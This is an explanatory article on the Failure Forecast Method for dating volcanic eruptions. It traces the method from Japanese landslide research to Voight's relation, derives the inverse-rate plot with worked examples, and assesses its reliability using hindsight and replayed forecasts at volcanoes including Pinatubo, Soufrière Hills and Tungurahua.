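# The Failure Forecast Method for eruption timing: how it works, its assumptions, and its reliability in retrospective use

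## What the method forecasts and where it came from

The Failure Forecast Method estimates when a volcano will erupt. It is based on a pattern volcanologists have seen before many eruptions, in which some measure of unrest, such as the number of earthquakes per day, rises faster and faster as the eruption approaches. A forecaster fits a curve to this rise and extends it to the time when the rate would become infinite. A real rate never becomes infinite, but forecasters assume that the rock fails at about that time and lets the magma out, so they use this "failure time" as an estimate of the eruption onset. In the simplest version, the forecaster plots the inverse rate (one divided by the rate) against time, draws a straight line through the points and reads off where the line meets zero.

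In engineering, "failure" means the breaking of a material under load, such as a metal bar or a hillside. Engineers developed the method's main ideas by studying hillsides, and Barry Voight, a geologist at Pennsylvania State University, applied them to volcanoes in 1988.

### What rising magma does to a volcano

Magma, molten rock underground, has to force its way up before it can erupt. It presses on the surrounding rock and fractures it, opening paths for heat, gas and more magma (US Geological Survey [USGS], 2019). Volcanologists call a measurable change of this kind a precursor when it comes before an eruption.

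Forecasters have used earthquakes more than any other precursor with this method. USGS's *Monitoring Volcano Seismicity Provides Insight to Volcanic Structure* describes a volcano-tectonic earthquake as the brittle breaking of rock, the same process that occurs on an ordinary fault. A long-period earthquake has a lower frequency and comes from cracks that resonate as magma and gas move towards the surface. Tremor is continuous shaking that can come from magma flowing through cracks or from earthquakes too close together in time to tell apart on the record.

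Counting earthquakes stops working when events overlap or tremor drowns them out. Observatories therefore also use Real-time Seismic Amplitude Measurement (RSAM), which averages the size of the shaking at a station over one or ten minutes. Reinold Cornelius and Barry Voight (1996), in *Real-time Seismic Amplitude Measurement (RSAM) and Seismic Spectral Amplitude Measurement (SSAM) Analyses*, point out that RSAM still measures seismic activity under these conditions.

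Ground movement can also speed up before an eruption. At Mount St. Helens, in the north-western United States, sticky magma swelled the lava dome for several weeks before each eruption of 1981 and 1982 and pushed the crater floor sideways against the crater walls. The movement sped up before the eruptions, and *Deformation monitoring at Mount St. Helens in 1981 and 1982* (Chadwick, Swanson and Iwatsubo, 1983) reports that this made predictions possible 3 to 19 days ahead. *Eruption prediction aided by electronic tiltmeter data at Mount St. Helens* (1983) describes measurements from tiltmeters, which record small changes in slope. The crater floor tilted faster for several days, then abruptly changed direction minutes to days before lava emerged, so a precursor need not keep accelerating until the eruption begins.

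Gas emissions are harder to interpret. At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, sulphur dioxide output rose to 5,000 tonnes a day on 28 May 1991, then dropped sharply by 5 June, a week before the first large explosions. Scientists there took the drop as a bad sign because it could mean the magma had become sealed in and pressure was building.

All these records are more useful as rates than as totals, because a running total rises even when activity is steady. Six hundred earthquakes in a month could mean twenty a day throughout, or a couple a day at the start and a hundred a day at the end, and only the second pattern shows acceleration. Rates also let a forecaster treat data from different instruments the same way. Millimetres of movement per day and earthquakes per day have different units, but both can follow the same steepening curve.

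### What a forecast date leaves out

People near a volcano want to know whether it will erupt, when, from which vent and how violently. The Failure Forecast Method gives only the time. A long-term forecast gave Tolbachik, a volcano in Kamchatka in the Russian Far East, a 0.7 probability of erupting between 1964 and 1978, which was useful for planning but too broad for deciding when to leave. *Prediction and characteristics of the 1975 eruption of Tolbachik volcano, Kamchatka* (Tokarev, 1978) describes how the character and location of a later earthquake swarm allowed a prediction of both time and place three days before the eruption of July 1975. The vent opened about 18 km from the central crater, and a failure time computed from earthquake rates alone would not have indicated that location.

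A failure time also assumes that an eruption will occur. Any straight line that slopes downward reaches zero somewhere, so the method produces a date even for unrest that fades away. Swarms of earthquakes precede most eruptions, but USGS notes that most swarms do not lead to one. A statistical error band around the date does not remove this uncertainty. Cornelius and Voight drew theirs at the 97.5% confidence level and warned that the figure describes the extrapolation of one set of data. It is not the probability that the volcano will erupt inside the band.

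Scientists at Mount St. Helens used "forecast" for a comparatively imprecise statement about coming activity and "prediction" for a comparatively precise one, usually covering a shorter period (*Forecasts and predictions of eruptive activity at Mount St. Helens, USA*, 1985). By that standard a failure time is nearer to a prediction, but the literature on the method mostly calls it a forecast.

### Hindsight fits, replayed forecasts and live forecasts

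If someone reports that the method dated an eruption to within a day, how impressive that is depends on what the analyst knew when drawing the line.

In a hindsight fit, the analyst uses the whole record up to the eruption's onset. This makes the method look better than it is, because the last points most strongly constrain where the line meets zero. By then the rate is at its highest and the inverse rate is already near zero, so little extrapolation remains. A forecaster working a week earlier has none of these points. Some fitting procedures also need the onset time as an input. One, known as the hindsight technique, uses it to estimate how sharply the precursor accelerates, so it works only in retrospect, as Bevilacqua and colleagues (2019) explain in *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation*. A good hindsight fit shows that the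 precursor followed the expected curve, but it does not establish whether anyone could have forecast the date.

A replayed forecast is a fairer test. The analyst works after the eruption but fits only the data available up to an earlier cutoff, then compares the computed date with the real one. Repeating this for successive days shows when the estimate became usable and whether it settled or kept changing. The analyst still has an advantage, because they know that an eruption came and can choose the seismic station, the type of earthquake and the starting day of the fit with that knowledge. Someone who tries several combinations and publishes the best is using the known eruption date to select the forecast. Fixing those choices by rule beforehand removes much of the problem, and including episodes of unrest that ended without an eruption removes more.

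Forecasters record a live forecast before they know the outcome, so they cannot tune it to fit. If the volcano stays quiet, the forecast counts as a false alarm, provided someone kept a record of it. A single live success therefore deserves more weight than one equally accurate fit made in hindsight, but establishing a success rate requires a full list of live forecasts, including the wrong ones.

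### From railway slopes to volcanoes

The method began with research on landslides along Japanese railways. M. Saito, who headed a soil mechanics laboratory at Japanese National Railways, needed to forecast when an unstable slope would collapse, because trains had to slow down near it and could not do so indefinitely. *Forecasting the Time of Occurrence of a Slope Failure* (Saito, 1965) describes tests in which researchers sprinkled full-scale slopes with water until the slopes collapsed. The surface began to stretch long before failure, but pressure inside the slope changed noticeably only just before it. Saito therefore chose to monitor strain, the stretching of the ground relative to its length.

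Laboratory tests on soil supplied the rule. When soil deforms at a steady rate, the time until it breaks is nearly inversely proportional to that rate:

log₁₀(time to failure) = 2.33 − 0.916 log₁₀(strain rate) ± 0.59

with time in minutes and strain rate in units of one ten-thousandth per minute. A slope stretching by one part in a million each minute should fail in about ten days. The ±0.59 is on a logarithmic scale, however, so it means a factor of nearly four either way, and the ten days could be anything from two and a half to thirty-nine.

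Saito reported one successful real-time forecast, for a 16-metre-high retaining wall on the Ooigawa Railroad. The wall began to move in the autumn of 1960; the railway stopped traffic on the morning of 13 December, and a 37-metre stretch fell the next day. The paper's comparison of the wall's movement with the formula is weaker evidence because it counts the time to failure back from the known date of collapse. Saito also reported that a slope above a new tunnel stretched so fast during a rainstorm that it might have failed within about a day if the rain had continued, but the slope held after the rain stopped.

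The 1965 rule applied only to steady movement, so it stopped working once a slope began to accelerate, which is when a railway most needs a date. Saito (1969), in *Forecasting Time of Slope Failure by Tertiary Creep*, addressed this by making the time left inversely proportional to the current strain rate, so that the rate doubles when the time left halves. The same relation underlies the straight inverse-rate line. Saito tested it retrospectively on a landslide at Asamushi that buried 80 metres of track in July 1966. Using records that began a week before the collapse, the estimates for the last three days were within a day of the actual collapse. Starting the record two days later doubled the error. On another slope, on the Soya Line, the ground moved fast but never collapsed, and the estimated date kept drifting. Saito suggested that such drift might identify slopes that would hold, though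 one example is weak evidence for that.

Volcanologists had meanwhile found a similar curve. Histories of the method usually cite P. I. Tokarev's work of 1971, but the central idea is in print eight years earlier, in Tokarev (1963), in *On a possibility of forecasting of Bezymianny Volcano eruptions*. Bezymianny, also in Kamchatka, erupted thirteen times between 1957 and 1961. Some of these eruptions came with no earthquakes beforehand, and for those the approach had nothing to work with. Before the stronger ones the first earthquake struck 30 to 50 days ahead, and others followed at shortening intervals. Tokarev took the square root of each earthquake's energy as a measure of the strain it released, and added these up day by day. The sum followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line it never reaches:

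accumulated strain = a + b / (T − t)

Here t is the time since the first earthquake, T is the date of the vertical line, and a and b are constants. Tokarev found that b was 335 in all four eruption cycles analysed, and that the eruptions began six days before T. With those two numbers fixed, the eruption date could be calculated from the earthquakes so far. Forecasts made seven to ten days ahead were off by at most three days.

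Tokarev took the value of b from the same four cycles, so the three-day accuracy figure does not come from a test on new eruptions. In real time, from the summer of 1959, Tokarev could tell about a week ahead that an eruption was coming, but reported that the early warnings could not yet include a date. Senyukov, who later monitored the same volcano, lists such warnings for October 1959, April 1960 and March 1961.

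*Forecasting volcanic eruptions from seismic data* (Tokarev, 1971) applies the hyperbola again to Bezymianny and extends it to two other volcanoes, Shiveluch in Kamchatka and Tokachi in Japan. The eruptions, which had all happened before the analysis, occurred roughly when the curve approached its vertical asymptote. Testing more volcanoes mattered because a curve that fits only one might reflect a local peculiarity.

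When the time left halves, Saito's rate doubles, whereas Tokarev's quadruples. Teruki Fukuzono found a more general rule that covers both through experiments reported in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall* (1985). Fukuzono ran artificial rain over large model slopes of loam and sand until they collapsed, and tracked the surface with extensometers, which measure stretching. Just before failure, the acceleration grew as a power of the velocity, with an exponent usually between 1.5 and 2.2. Tokarev's hyperbola corresponds to 1.5 and Saito's relation to 2. Fukuzono also introduced the method's characteristic plot, one divided by velocity against time, which is straight when the exponent is 2 and bends otherwise. Landslide engineers still use it; Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied it to rock slopes.

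In a 1988 article in *Nature* that cites all three of these predecessors, Voight argued that the same equation, now often called Voight's relation, could be applied to ground movement, earthquake activity or gas at a volcano as well as to the displacement of a slope. His cases were all past events, and included crater measurements from Mount St. Helens, Tokarev's strain record from Bezymianny in 1960 and the 1963 landslide above Italy's Vajont Dam. Observers at Mount St. Helens had already predicted eruptions without the equation. Swanson, Casadevall and colleagues (1983), in *Predicting eruptions at Mount St. Helens, June 1980 through December 1982*, count thirteen eruptions predicted in real time, the last seven three days to three weeks ahead, from earthquakes, deformation and some gas data. Voight's equation added a calculation that others could repeat. A year later, in *A Relation to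 Describe Rate-Dependent Material Failure*, Voight (1989) extended the claim to metals, ice, concrete, rock and soil under roughly constant stress and temperature. It is far from obvious that a volcano filling with magma meets that condition.

Cornelius and Voight (1995) then turned the equation into a working procedure in *Graphical and PC-software analysis of volcano eruption precursors*. They compared one graphical and four numerical ways of fitting the equation, supplied PC software, and replaced the single date with an "eruption window" that reflects the scatter in the data. They still called the method experimental, and they found that the hindsight technique tends to give too early a date when used before an eruption.

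By then they had made a live forecast of their own. On 11 June 1991 they received RSAM graphs from Pinatubo by fax in Pennsylvania, and their straight-line fit correctly predicted an eruption on about 12 June. They sent the result when their fax office opened the next morning, after the eruption had begun.

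## From an accelerating rate to a date: the equation and the inverse-rate plot

Cornelius and Voight got their Pinatubo date from a straight line, which is the simplest case of a more general equation. Voight's relation connects the rate of a precursor with its acceleration, meaning how fast the rate itself is growing:

acceleration = A × rate^α

The forecaster estimates the constants A and α from the record. The exponent α controls how strongly the acceleration responds to the rate. Doubling the rate doubles the acceleration when α = 1 and quadruples it when α = 2. Kilburn (2018), in *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions*, describes α as the strength of a feedback, because a higher rate brings a larger acceleration, which raises the rate more quickly. A depends on the units of the record, but α is a pure number, so a forecaster can compare its value for an earthquake count with its value for a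 tiltmeter.

The relation is empirical, and whether a volcano should obey it is a separate question about how rock cracks.

### From the equation to a failure time

Voight's relation contains no date. To get one, the forecaster has to integrate it, which means finding the curve of rate against time that has the right acceleration at every moment. The calculation is easiest if one follows the quantity rate^(1−α) instead of the rate. By the chain rule of calculus, this quantity changes with time at a speed of

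(1 − α) × rate^(−α) × acceleration

Voight's relation lets us replace the acceleration with A × rate^α. The two powers of the rate then cancel, so rate^(1−α) changes at a constant speed, (1 − α)A. Plotted against time, it follows a straight line, however steeply the rate itself curves upwards.

If α is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − α is negative. The quantity rate^(1−α) therefore shrinks as the rate grows, and it reaches zero when the rate becomes infinite. That moment is the failure time, t_f. Counting back from it at constant speed gives

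rate^(1−α) = A(α − 1)(t_f − t)

and dividing by A(α − 1) gives the time left:

t_f − t = rate^(1−α) / [A(α − 1)]

A forecaster who knows α, A and the present rate can calculate the date from this.

The same result, solved for the rate, is a power law:

rate = k(t_f − t)^(−p), with p = 1/(α − 1)

where k is another constant, equal to [A(α − 1)]^(−p). Many papers report p instead of α. It describes how the rate grows as time runs out: each time the remaining time halves, the rate multiplies by 2^p. Saito's landslide relation has p = 1 and Tokarev's hyperbola has p = 2. A larger α means a smaller p, which may look backwards. The reason is that with a large α the rate stays low for most of the sequence and does nearly all its climbing at the very end.

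The derivation fails at α = 1 because 1 − α is zero. Voight's relation then becomes acceleration = A × rate, whose solution is exponential growth. The rate doubles every 0.69/A days but never becomes infinite, so there is no failure time. If α is below 1, growth is slower still and there is again no date. Exponential growth can occur before real eruptions. Soufrière Hills, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, erupted in November 1995 after about 350 years of quiet, and Kilburn fits its volcano-tectonic earthquakes from January to July of that year with an exponential that doubles about every 39 days. Extending that curve would never have produced an eruption date, however good the fit.

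### The inverse-rate plot

With α = 2 the equation becomes very simple. The exponent 1 − α is −1, the factor α − 1 is 1, and what remains is

1/rate = A(t_f − t)

The inverse rate falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the failure time.

Suppose a seismic network records 10 earthquakes a day on day 0, then 12.5 on day 2, 16.7 on day 4, 25 on day 6 and 50 on day 8. On an ordinary graph these points form a steepening curve that is hard to extrapolate by eye. The inverse rates are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. They fall by 0.01 a day, so A is 0.01, and a straight line through them reaches zero on day 10. On the evening of day 8 the forecaster would estimate that about two days remain.

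When α = 2, the time left equals the time the rate most recently took to double, which gives a quick check on this answer. The rate doubled from 25 to 50 between day 6 and day 8, so the time left is again two days.

The plot also makes early changes easier to see. On an ordinary graph, the rise from 10 to 12.5 earthquakes a day looks small beside the later rise from 25 to 50, but both lower the inverse rate by 0.02. Cornelius and Voight count this as one of the plot's main advantages, along with a nearly straight trend being less ambiguous to extrapolate than a steep curve.

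The forecaster also does not need to calibrate the instrument. If the network had detected only half of the earthquakes throughout, every inverse rate would be twice as large, and the line would be twice as steep but would still reach zero on day 10. Cornelius and Voight could therefore use raw RSAM counts from Pinatubo without converting them into energy. This works only if the proportion of missed earthquakes stays the same.

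Soufrière Hills supplies a real line of this kind. By November 1995 its earthquakes no longer followed the exponential curve, and Kilburn gives the mean daily rate for the first two weeks of the month as

1/rate = 0.037 − 0.0024t

with t in days from the start of November. The rate begins at 27 earthquakes a day, and the line reaches zero after a little over 15 days. The volcano erupted on 15 November. This is a hindsight fit to data that run up to the day before the eruption.

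### Drawing a straight line through a curve

For any other α above 1, the equation still gives a failure time, but the inverse-rate plot is curved. If α is between 1 and 2, the inverse rate falls steeply at first and then flattens as it nears the axis. If α is above 2, it falls gently at first and steeply at the end. A forecaster who assumes α = 2 fits a straight line in either case and gets the wrong date.

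The table below uses made-up records to show the size of the error. Each column starts at 10 earthquakes a day and follows Voight's relation exactly, with a true failure time of day 10. The last row gives the failure date predicted by a least-squares straight line fitted to all five inverse rates.

| Day | Earthquakes a day, α = 1.5 | Earthquakes a day, α = 2 | Earthquakes a day, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
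| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 62.5 | 25 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 250 | 50 | 22.4 |
| Date from the straight line | day 7.7 | day 10 | day 15 |

With α = 1.5, the steep early part of the curve makes the line too steep, so it reaches zero too early, in this case before the last measurement. With α = 3, the gentle early part makes the line too shallow, and the predicted date is five days late. The late date is the more dangerous error for people living near the volcano.

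Leaving out the older points reduces the error but does not remove it. A line tangent to the latest part of the curve reaches zero after α − 1 times the true remaining time. That is half the remaining time when α is 1.5, 70% of it when α is 1.7, and 1.5 times it when α is 2.5.

The forecast date also moves as new data arrive. A forecaster with the α = 1.5 record would compute day 6.9 on day 6 and day 7.7 on day 8, so the date keeps moving later. With α = 3, it moves earlier, from day 16.5 to day 15. This complicates Saito's suggestion that a drifting date might identify slopes that will not fail, because a record with α below 2 produces a date that drifts later even when the record ends in failure.

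The error from fitting a straight line depends on how far α is from 2, and published ranges for α differ. Cornelius and Voight put typical values between 1.5 and 2.2. Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation*, give 1.7 to 2.3 for most observations at volcanoes. Kilburn gives 1 to 2 and argues that α can rise from 1 to 2 within a single sequence, as the two fits for Soufrière Hills suggest. Hao, Yang and Elsworth (2017), in *An accelerating precursor to predict “time-to-failure” in creep and volcanic eruptions*, collected values from 1 to 3.3 for volcanoes, slopes and laboratory tests. The 3.3 comes from only three data points before the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, and seven points from the same eruption gave 2.1, so some of the spread probably reflects short records rather than real differences between volcanoes.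 α = 2 is a reasonable default, but at the low end of these ranges a straight-line forecast can be off by half the remaining time.

### Stopping the line before zero

Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) point out in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* that the infinite rate at t_f is unphysical. When α is 2 or less, the running total in the equation also becomes infinite by t_f, so the ground would have to move infinitely far. For slopes, *Towards Landslide Predictions* interprets the infinite velocity as the change from accelerating creep to complete instability. Once the mass is moving that fast, its inertia matters, and Voight's relation does not include inertia.

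If the rock fails at a high but finite rate, it fails before t_f, so Cornelius and Voight treat the time of infinite rate as an upper limit. *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time* (Voight and Cornelius, 1991) extends the inverse-rate curve to a value chosen in advance instead of to zero. In the worked example, a forecaster who expected the eruption to start at 500 earthquakes a day would stop the line at an inverse rate of 0.002, which it reaches on day 9.8. If the forecaster expected 200 a day, the line would stop at 0.005, on day 9.5.

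These corrections are small because the line falls at a constant slope all the way to the axis. With α below 2, the curve flattens near the axis and the choice of failure rate matters more. If the rock fails when the rate reaches ten times its present value, failure comes before t_f by 10% of the time left until t_f when α is 2, 20% when α is 1.7 and 32% when α is 1.5.

When α is below 2, fitting a straight line makes the forecast date too early, while assuming an infinite rate at failure makes it too late. If α is 1.5, t_f is ten days away and the rock fails at ten times the present rate, failure comes after 6.8 days. A tangent line extended to zero gives 5 days, which is less than two days too early. Had the rock held until t_f, the same forecast would have been five days too early. A forecaster cannot count on the two errors cancelling, but partial cancellation may help explain why straight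 lines sometimes do better than the value of α would suggest.

Cornelius and Voight tried a finite failure rate on the Pinatubo record in hindsight, using curves instead of straight lines. The first large explosions had already happened on 12 and 13 June 1991, and the question was when activity would resume. The failure rate was unknown, so they arbitrarily took ten times the last measured rate. With data up to 19:30 on 13 June, α was 1.70, and the forecast was 04:00 on 15 June with an infinite rate and 19:15 on 14 June with the finite rate. With data up to 09:30 on 14 June, α was 1.63, and the forecasts for 15 June were 13:30 with an infinite rate and 08:00 with the finite rate.

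Explosions resumed at 13:09 on 14 June, and the climactic eruption began at 13:42 the next day. Using a finite rate therefore moved the first forecast date closer to the renewed explosions but moved the second further from the climax, which the infinite-rate date had missed by only twelve minutes. Two fits to one eruption are too few to show which convention is better.

A forecaster can estimate the failure rate from the peak rates recorded before earlier eruptions of the same volcano. If the volcano has been quiet for centuries, no such records exist, and forecasters instead usually solve for the time when the rate becomes infinite. When α is below 1, there is no such time. In a fit to the Pinatubo data up to 02:30 on 14 June, a lull in the shaking lowered α to 0.20, so a forecast date would have required an assumed failure rate.

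A lull can also come between the peak rate and the eruption. The rock may have failed at the forecast time but the magma arrives later, so an eruption may not have started even by the "upper limit".

### The 1995 techniques and what each needs

The five techniques in *Graphical and PC-software analysis of volcano eruption precursors* all start from a list of times and rates but differ in what else the analyst must supply.

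In the graphical technique, the inverse-rate plot, the analyst extends the trend to the time axis by eye or with a ruler. The only other input is a judgement about the trend's shape. The trend can be curved, but most users assume α = 2 and draw a straight line.

The log-rate versus log-acceleration technique estimates α directly. Taking logarithms of Voight's relation gives

log(acceleration) = α log(rate) + log A

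so a plot of one logarithm against the other is a straight line with slope α. The analyst does not need to know the failure time but does need accelerations, which no instrument in the network records. They have to come from differences between successive rates, and these scatter badly. On a day when activity slackens the acceleration is negative and has no logarithm, so the analyst has to drop the point or shift the data.

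The technique produces errors even when the data have no scatter. In the worked example, the rate changes so much within each two-day interval that the differences give α = 1.91 instead of 2, and the predicted failure time is day 10.5 instead of day 10, a large error when only two days remain.

The hindsight technique avoids accelerations by using the power law. Its equation is

log(rate) = −p log(t_f − t) + log k

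and the slope of the line gives p, and through it α. The known failure time goes into the horizontal axis. The technique generally constrains α better than log-rate against log-acceleration does, as Bevilacqua and colleagues found for records from Mount St. Helens, Bezymianny and the Vajont landslide. It constrains A poorly. Its main use is to learn a volcano's α from past eruptions, in the hope that the next one will behave similarly.

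The linearized least-squares technique relies on rate^(1−α) following a straight line over time for any α above 1. The analyst chooses a value of α, raises each rate to the power 1−α, fits a line and reads off the date when it reaches zero. For the α = 1.5 record in the table, the analyst plots one over the square root of the rate. The five points lie exactly on a line that reaches zero on day 10, whereas the ordinary inverse-rate plot gave day 7.7.

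The technique needs a starting value of α. Bevilacqua and colleagues take it from one of the two logarithmic techniques, while Cornelius and Voight repeat the linearization, adjusting α as they go. In 1995 they judged this the most robust of the numerical techniques and expected it to be the most practical.

The last technique, a nonlinear least-squares fit, fits the curve directly to the rates. A computer searches for the values of α, A and t_f that bring the curve closest to the data. The analyst does not have to supply α, accelerations or the failure time. Its drawback in 1995 was that it needed special, more complex software, which is hardly an obstacle now. *Rate-based structural health monitoring using permanently installed sensors* describes the same approach for damage in engineered structures.

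A more lasting difficulty is that α and t_f can compensate for each other, because a sharper curve that ends later may fit the early data about as well as a gentler one that ends sooner. Handwerger, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-sensor remote sensing captures geometry and slow-to-fast sliding transition*, encountered this problem with the Mud Creek landslide, which buried a stretch of California's coastal highway in May 2017. Their retrospective fit gave p = 1.02, almost exactly the straight-line case. They then replayed the forecast, adding the satellite measurements step by step. With p fixed at 1, the estimate settled on the true date between 27 and 6 days beforehand. With p free, the most likely date ended up a few days late, and an earlier burst of movement caused a stronger false alarm. Fixing p helped because 1 happened to be the right value, which a forecaster would not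 have known in advance.

A later linearization does without α altogether. Dividing the rate by the acceleration gives

rate / acceleration = (α − 1)(t_f − t)

which is a straight line to the failure time for every α above 1, with α affecting only the slope. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A relation to predict the failure of materials*, derived this relation. Hao and colleagues tested it the following year on granite samples under constant load and on two old eruption records, Bezymianny in 1960 and Mount St. Helens in October 1986. Both eruption dates came out less than two days early, about as good as the ordinary method.

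The drawback is that the analyst needs accelerations again, and these are scattered. In the granite tests, only the points close to failure fell on the line. For one sample, including the earlier points in the fit gave a failure time that had already passed.

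## Choosing and preparing the monitoring record

All of these techniques start from a list of times and rates. *Graphical and PC-software analysis of volcano eruption precursors* allows almost any measure of a volcano's deformation or energy release as input. The forecaster therefore has to choose a signal, decide which earthquakes to include, and set their minimum size, the length of the time bins, and the starting point for the fit. Any of these choices can move the forecast date, sometimes by more than the time left before the eruption.

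### Which signal to use

Earthquake counts are the usual choice because observatories produce them routinely, but they become unreliable late in a sequence, when events overlap.

A large explosion at Tungurahua, Ecuador, on 14 July 2013 shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of signal. Beforehand, long-period earthquakes came at almost regular intervals, and the gaps between them shrank from more than ten minutes to less than ten seconds over about a day. In *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes*, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2018) fitted three signals from the same seismic station. The earthquake rate gave p = 1.05, for which the inverse-rate plot is nearly straight. The average earthquake amplitude gave p = 0.23 and RSAM gave 0.38, which correspond to α of about 5.3 and 3.6. A forecast that assumed α = 2 would have been about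 right using earthquake counts but much too late using RSAM.

Earthquake counts underestimated the true rate in the last 200 minutes because each earthquake shook the station for 20 to 30 seconds and the events ran together. When Bell and colleagues replayed the forecast step by step, the estimate stayed about an hour late until 90% of the sequence had passed, then became even later. Amplitude and RSAM kept rising to the end. Bell and colleagues suggest starting with earthquake times and adding the other two signals close to the eruption.

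Their simulations also give a reason to interpret the RSAM curve cautiously, because its sharp final rise may come partly from overlapping earthquakes. When earthquakes overlap, their signals add up, so the measured amplitude rises like a power law even if every simulated earthquake is the same size. The real record looked most like simulations in which earthquakes grew steadily larger while their rate accelerated.

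Using cumulative seismic moment is another way to reduce the effect of missing earthquakes. Seismic moment measures an earthquake's size based on how far and over what area a fault slips. Tepp (2021), in *Material failure and caldera collapse*, used the cumulative total at Kilauea, in Hawaii, where magma drained from beneath the summit in 2018 and the ground above dropped in 62 sudden collapses, most of them after a swarm of earthquakes. The earthquake rate levelled off about ten hours into a typical cycle, but the average magnitude kept rising for about twenty, which Tepp took as a sign that the catalogue was missing small earthquakes. These hardly change the total moment, because an increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times the moment. However, a few large earthquakes can dominate the total.

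Even with the better signal, Tepp could not forecast the individual collapses or the end of the eruption. For most full cycles α was below 1, and the equation has no failure time for such values.

Satellite positioning measures ground movement, so it avoids the problem of overlapping earthquakes. Tepp averaged positions taken every five seconds over ten minutes to reduce the noise, but in most of the first twelve cycles the ground moved too little for a useful fit. Falling cliffs later cut off two of the three stations. From about 1 July, two stations on the same side of the crater began to move differently, probably because a new fault had put one on a separate block. A single positioning station or tiltmeter may reflect only the motion of the ground beneath it, so a disagreement between neighbouring instruments is worth investigating before fitting a line to either record.

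### Shaking that grows because the magma gets closer

*Forecasting the onset of volcanic eruptions using the increase in seismicity* (Aji, Taisne and Chardot, 2024) proposes a different reason for accelerating seismic signals. Magma has to rise to erupt, and if the source of the shaking rises with it, a station near the vent records stronger shaking even when the source does not otherwise change.

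A source moving towards a station can produce a signal that looks like failing rock. Suppose amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, and the source climbs straight towards the station at a constant speed. The inverse amplitude is then proportional to the remaining distance, so it falls along a straight line and reaches zero when the source arrives. The inverse-rate plot for α = 2 has the same shape, but here no fracture has accelerated. Real rock also absorbs some of the waves, which bends the line.

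Dividing the amplitude at one station by the amplitude at another helps because a stronger source raises both, so the ratio depends mainly on where the source is. Aji and colleagues tried amplitudes and amplitude ratios on synthetic data and on the 2 January 2010 eruption of Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion. The synthetic tests gave reasonable eruption times. The real data gave information about when the magma chamber failed, when the magma travelled and when the eruption began. One past eruption does not establish how regularly the approach would work at this volcano, which erupts often. Magma moving sideways would also change the ratio without getting closer to the surface.

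The signal at Whakaari (White Island), New Zealand, was more unusual. Several weeks before the eruption of 9 December 2019, tremor began to arrive in bands with shorter and shorter gaps between them. *Accurate hindcasting of explosive eruptions at Whakaari, New Zealand* extrapolates the shrinking gaps to zero to estimate the eruption time. A gap between events is already an inverse rate, so the analyst does not need a daily count. The estimate, available at least a week ahead, was within 10.2 hours of the eruption, and the same procedure came within 2.61 hours of the eruption of 27 April 2016. Both results were obtained in hindsight, and their 95% ranges were 2.8 and 2.2 days wide, so the method could not have guaranteed errors of only a few hours.

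### Which earthquakes to include

The volcano's recent history helps determine which type of earthquake to count. Bell and colleagues note that volcano-tectonic earthquakes are common at volcanoes becoming active again after a long dormancy. At volcanoes with an open conduit, such as Tungurahua, they are scarcer and long-period earthquakes dominate before eruptions, so counting only volcano-tectonic events would leave little data to fit.

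Location matters too. Bell and Kilburn (2008), in *Patterns of accelerating rates of volcano-tectonic seismicity preceding basaltic flank eruptions*, found accelerating rates at Kilauea among earthquakes around the shallow magma reservoir. A count that takes in the whole volcano can bury such a trend under unrelated earthquakes. (The trend they found was exponential, so it would not have supplied a failure time anyway.)

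Salvage and Neuberg (2016), in *Using a cross correlation technique to refine the accuracy*, sorted low-frequency earthquakes at Soufrière Hills volcano by the shape of their waveforms. Earthquakes with nearly identical waveforms must come from nearly the same place and the same process. If several sources under a volcano accelerate at different times, the combined count can obscure each source's acceleration, so they hoped a single source would follow the equation better. The sorting builds on Green and Neuberg (2006), who grouped events at the same volcano into families in *Waveform classification of volcanic low-frequency earthquake swarms*.

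Salvage and Neuberg applied the method to three collapses of the lava dome, on 25 June 1997, 12 July 2003 and 11 February 2010, rather than to the start of the eruption, which had been going on since 1995. For the first two collapses, they began with events picked out by an automatic trigger, which responds when recent shaking rises to four times its average over the past minute. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 5 hertz and compared ten-second waveforms from a single station, counting two as a match if their correlation was above 0.7 (a correlation of 1 means they have the same shape). They averaged each group of matching events into a template, then searched the continuous record for more events that matched it.

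For 22 to 25 June 1997, this gave 7,653 matches, compared with 1,435 events from the trigger, which they describe as a fivefold increase. The real increase is probably smaller, because 7,653 is the total over eleven templates, and two of these were so similar (correlation 0.93) that the same earthquake could easily match both.

They then averaged the event rate over each swarm and fitted a straight line to the inverse rates, assuming α = 2. The table gives the main results. R² is the share of the variation in the inverse rates that the line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit).

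| Collapse | Earthquakes in the fit | Error in the date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | All triggered low-frequency events | 2 h 29 min late | 0.63 |
| June 1997 | Single family with the smallest error | 2 h 57 min early | 0.59 |
| June 1997 | Single family with the best fit | 5 h 12 min early | 0.94 |
| June 1997 | Three families merged, first three swarms left out | under 2 h | 0.91 |
| July 2003 | All low-frequency events | 19 h 40 min early | 0.54 |
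| July 2003 | One family, all swarms | about 2 days late | 0.51 |
| July 2003 | One family, last swarm left out | about 3 h 20 min early | 0.82 |

For June 1997, sorting did not improve the forecast times from individual families, although the paper's abstract reports that it greatly improved them for both collapses. Every family gave a larger error than the unsorted events, from about 3 to 13 hours, and one showed no acceleration at all. Sorting did improve the fit, but a line can fit the points well and still reach zero at the wrong time. R² is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast time, especially with only a handful of swarms. Merging three similar families brought the error below two hours, but only after the first three swarms were left out.

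In July 2003, sorting helped only when the last swarm was left out, and the method has no rule for leaving out the newest data. A forecaster working after the third swarm would have had a good date, but including the slightly slower fourth swarm would have moved the forecast to more than two days after the collapse.

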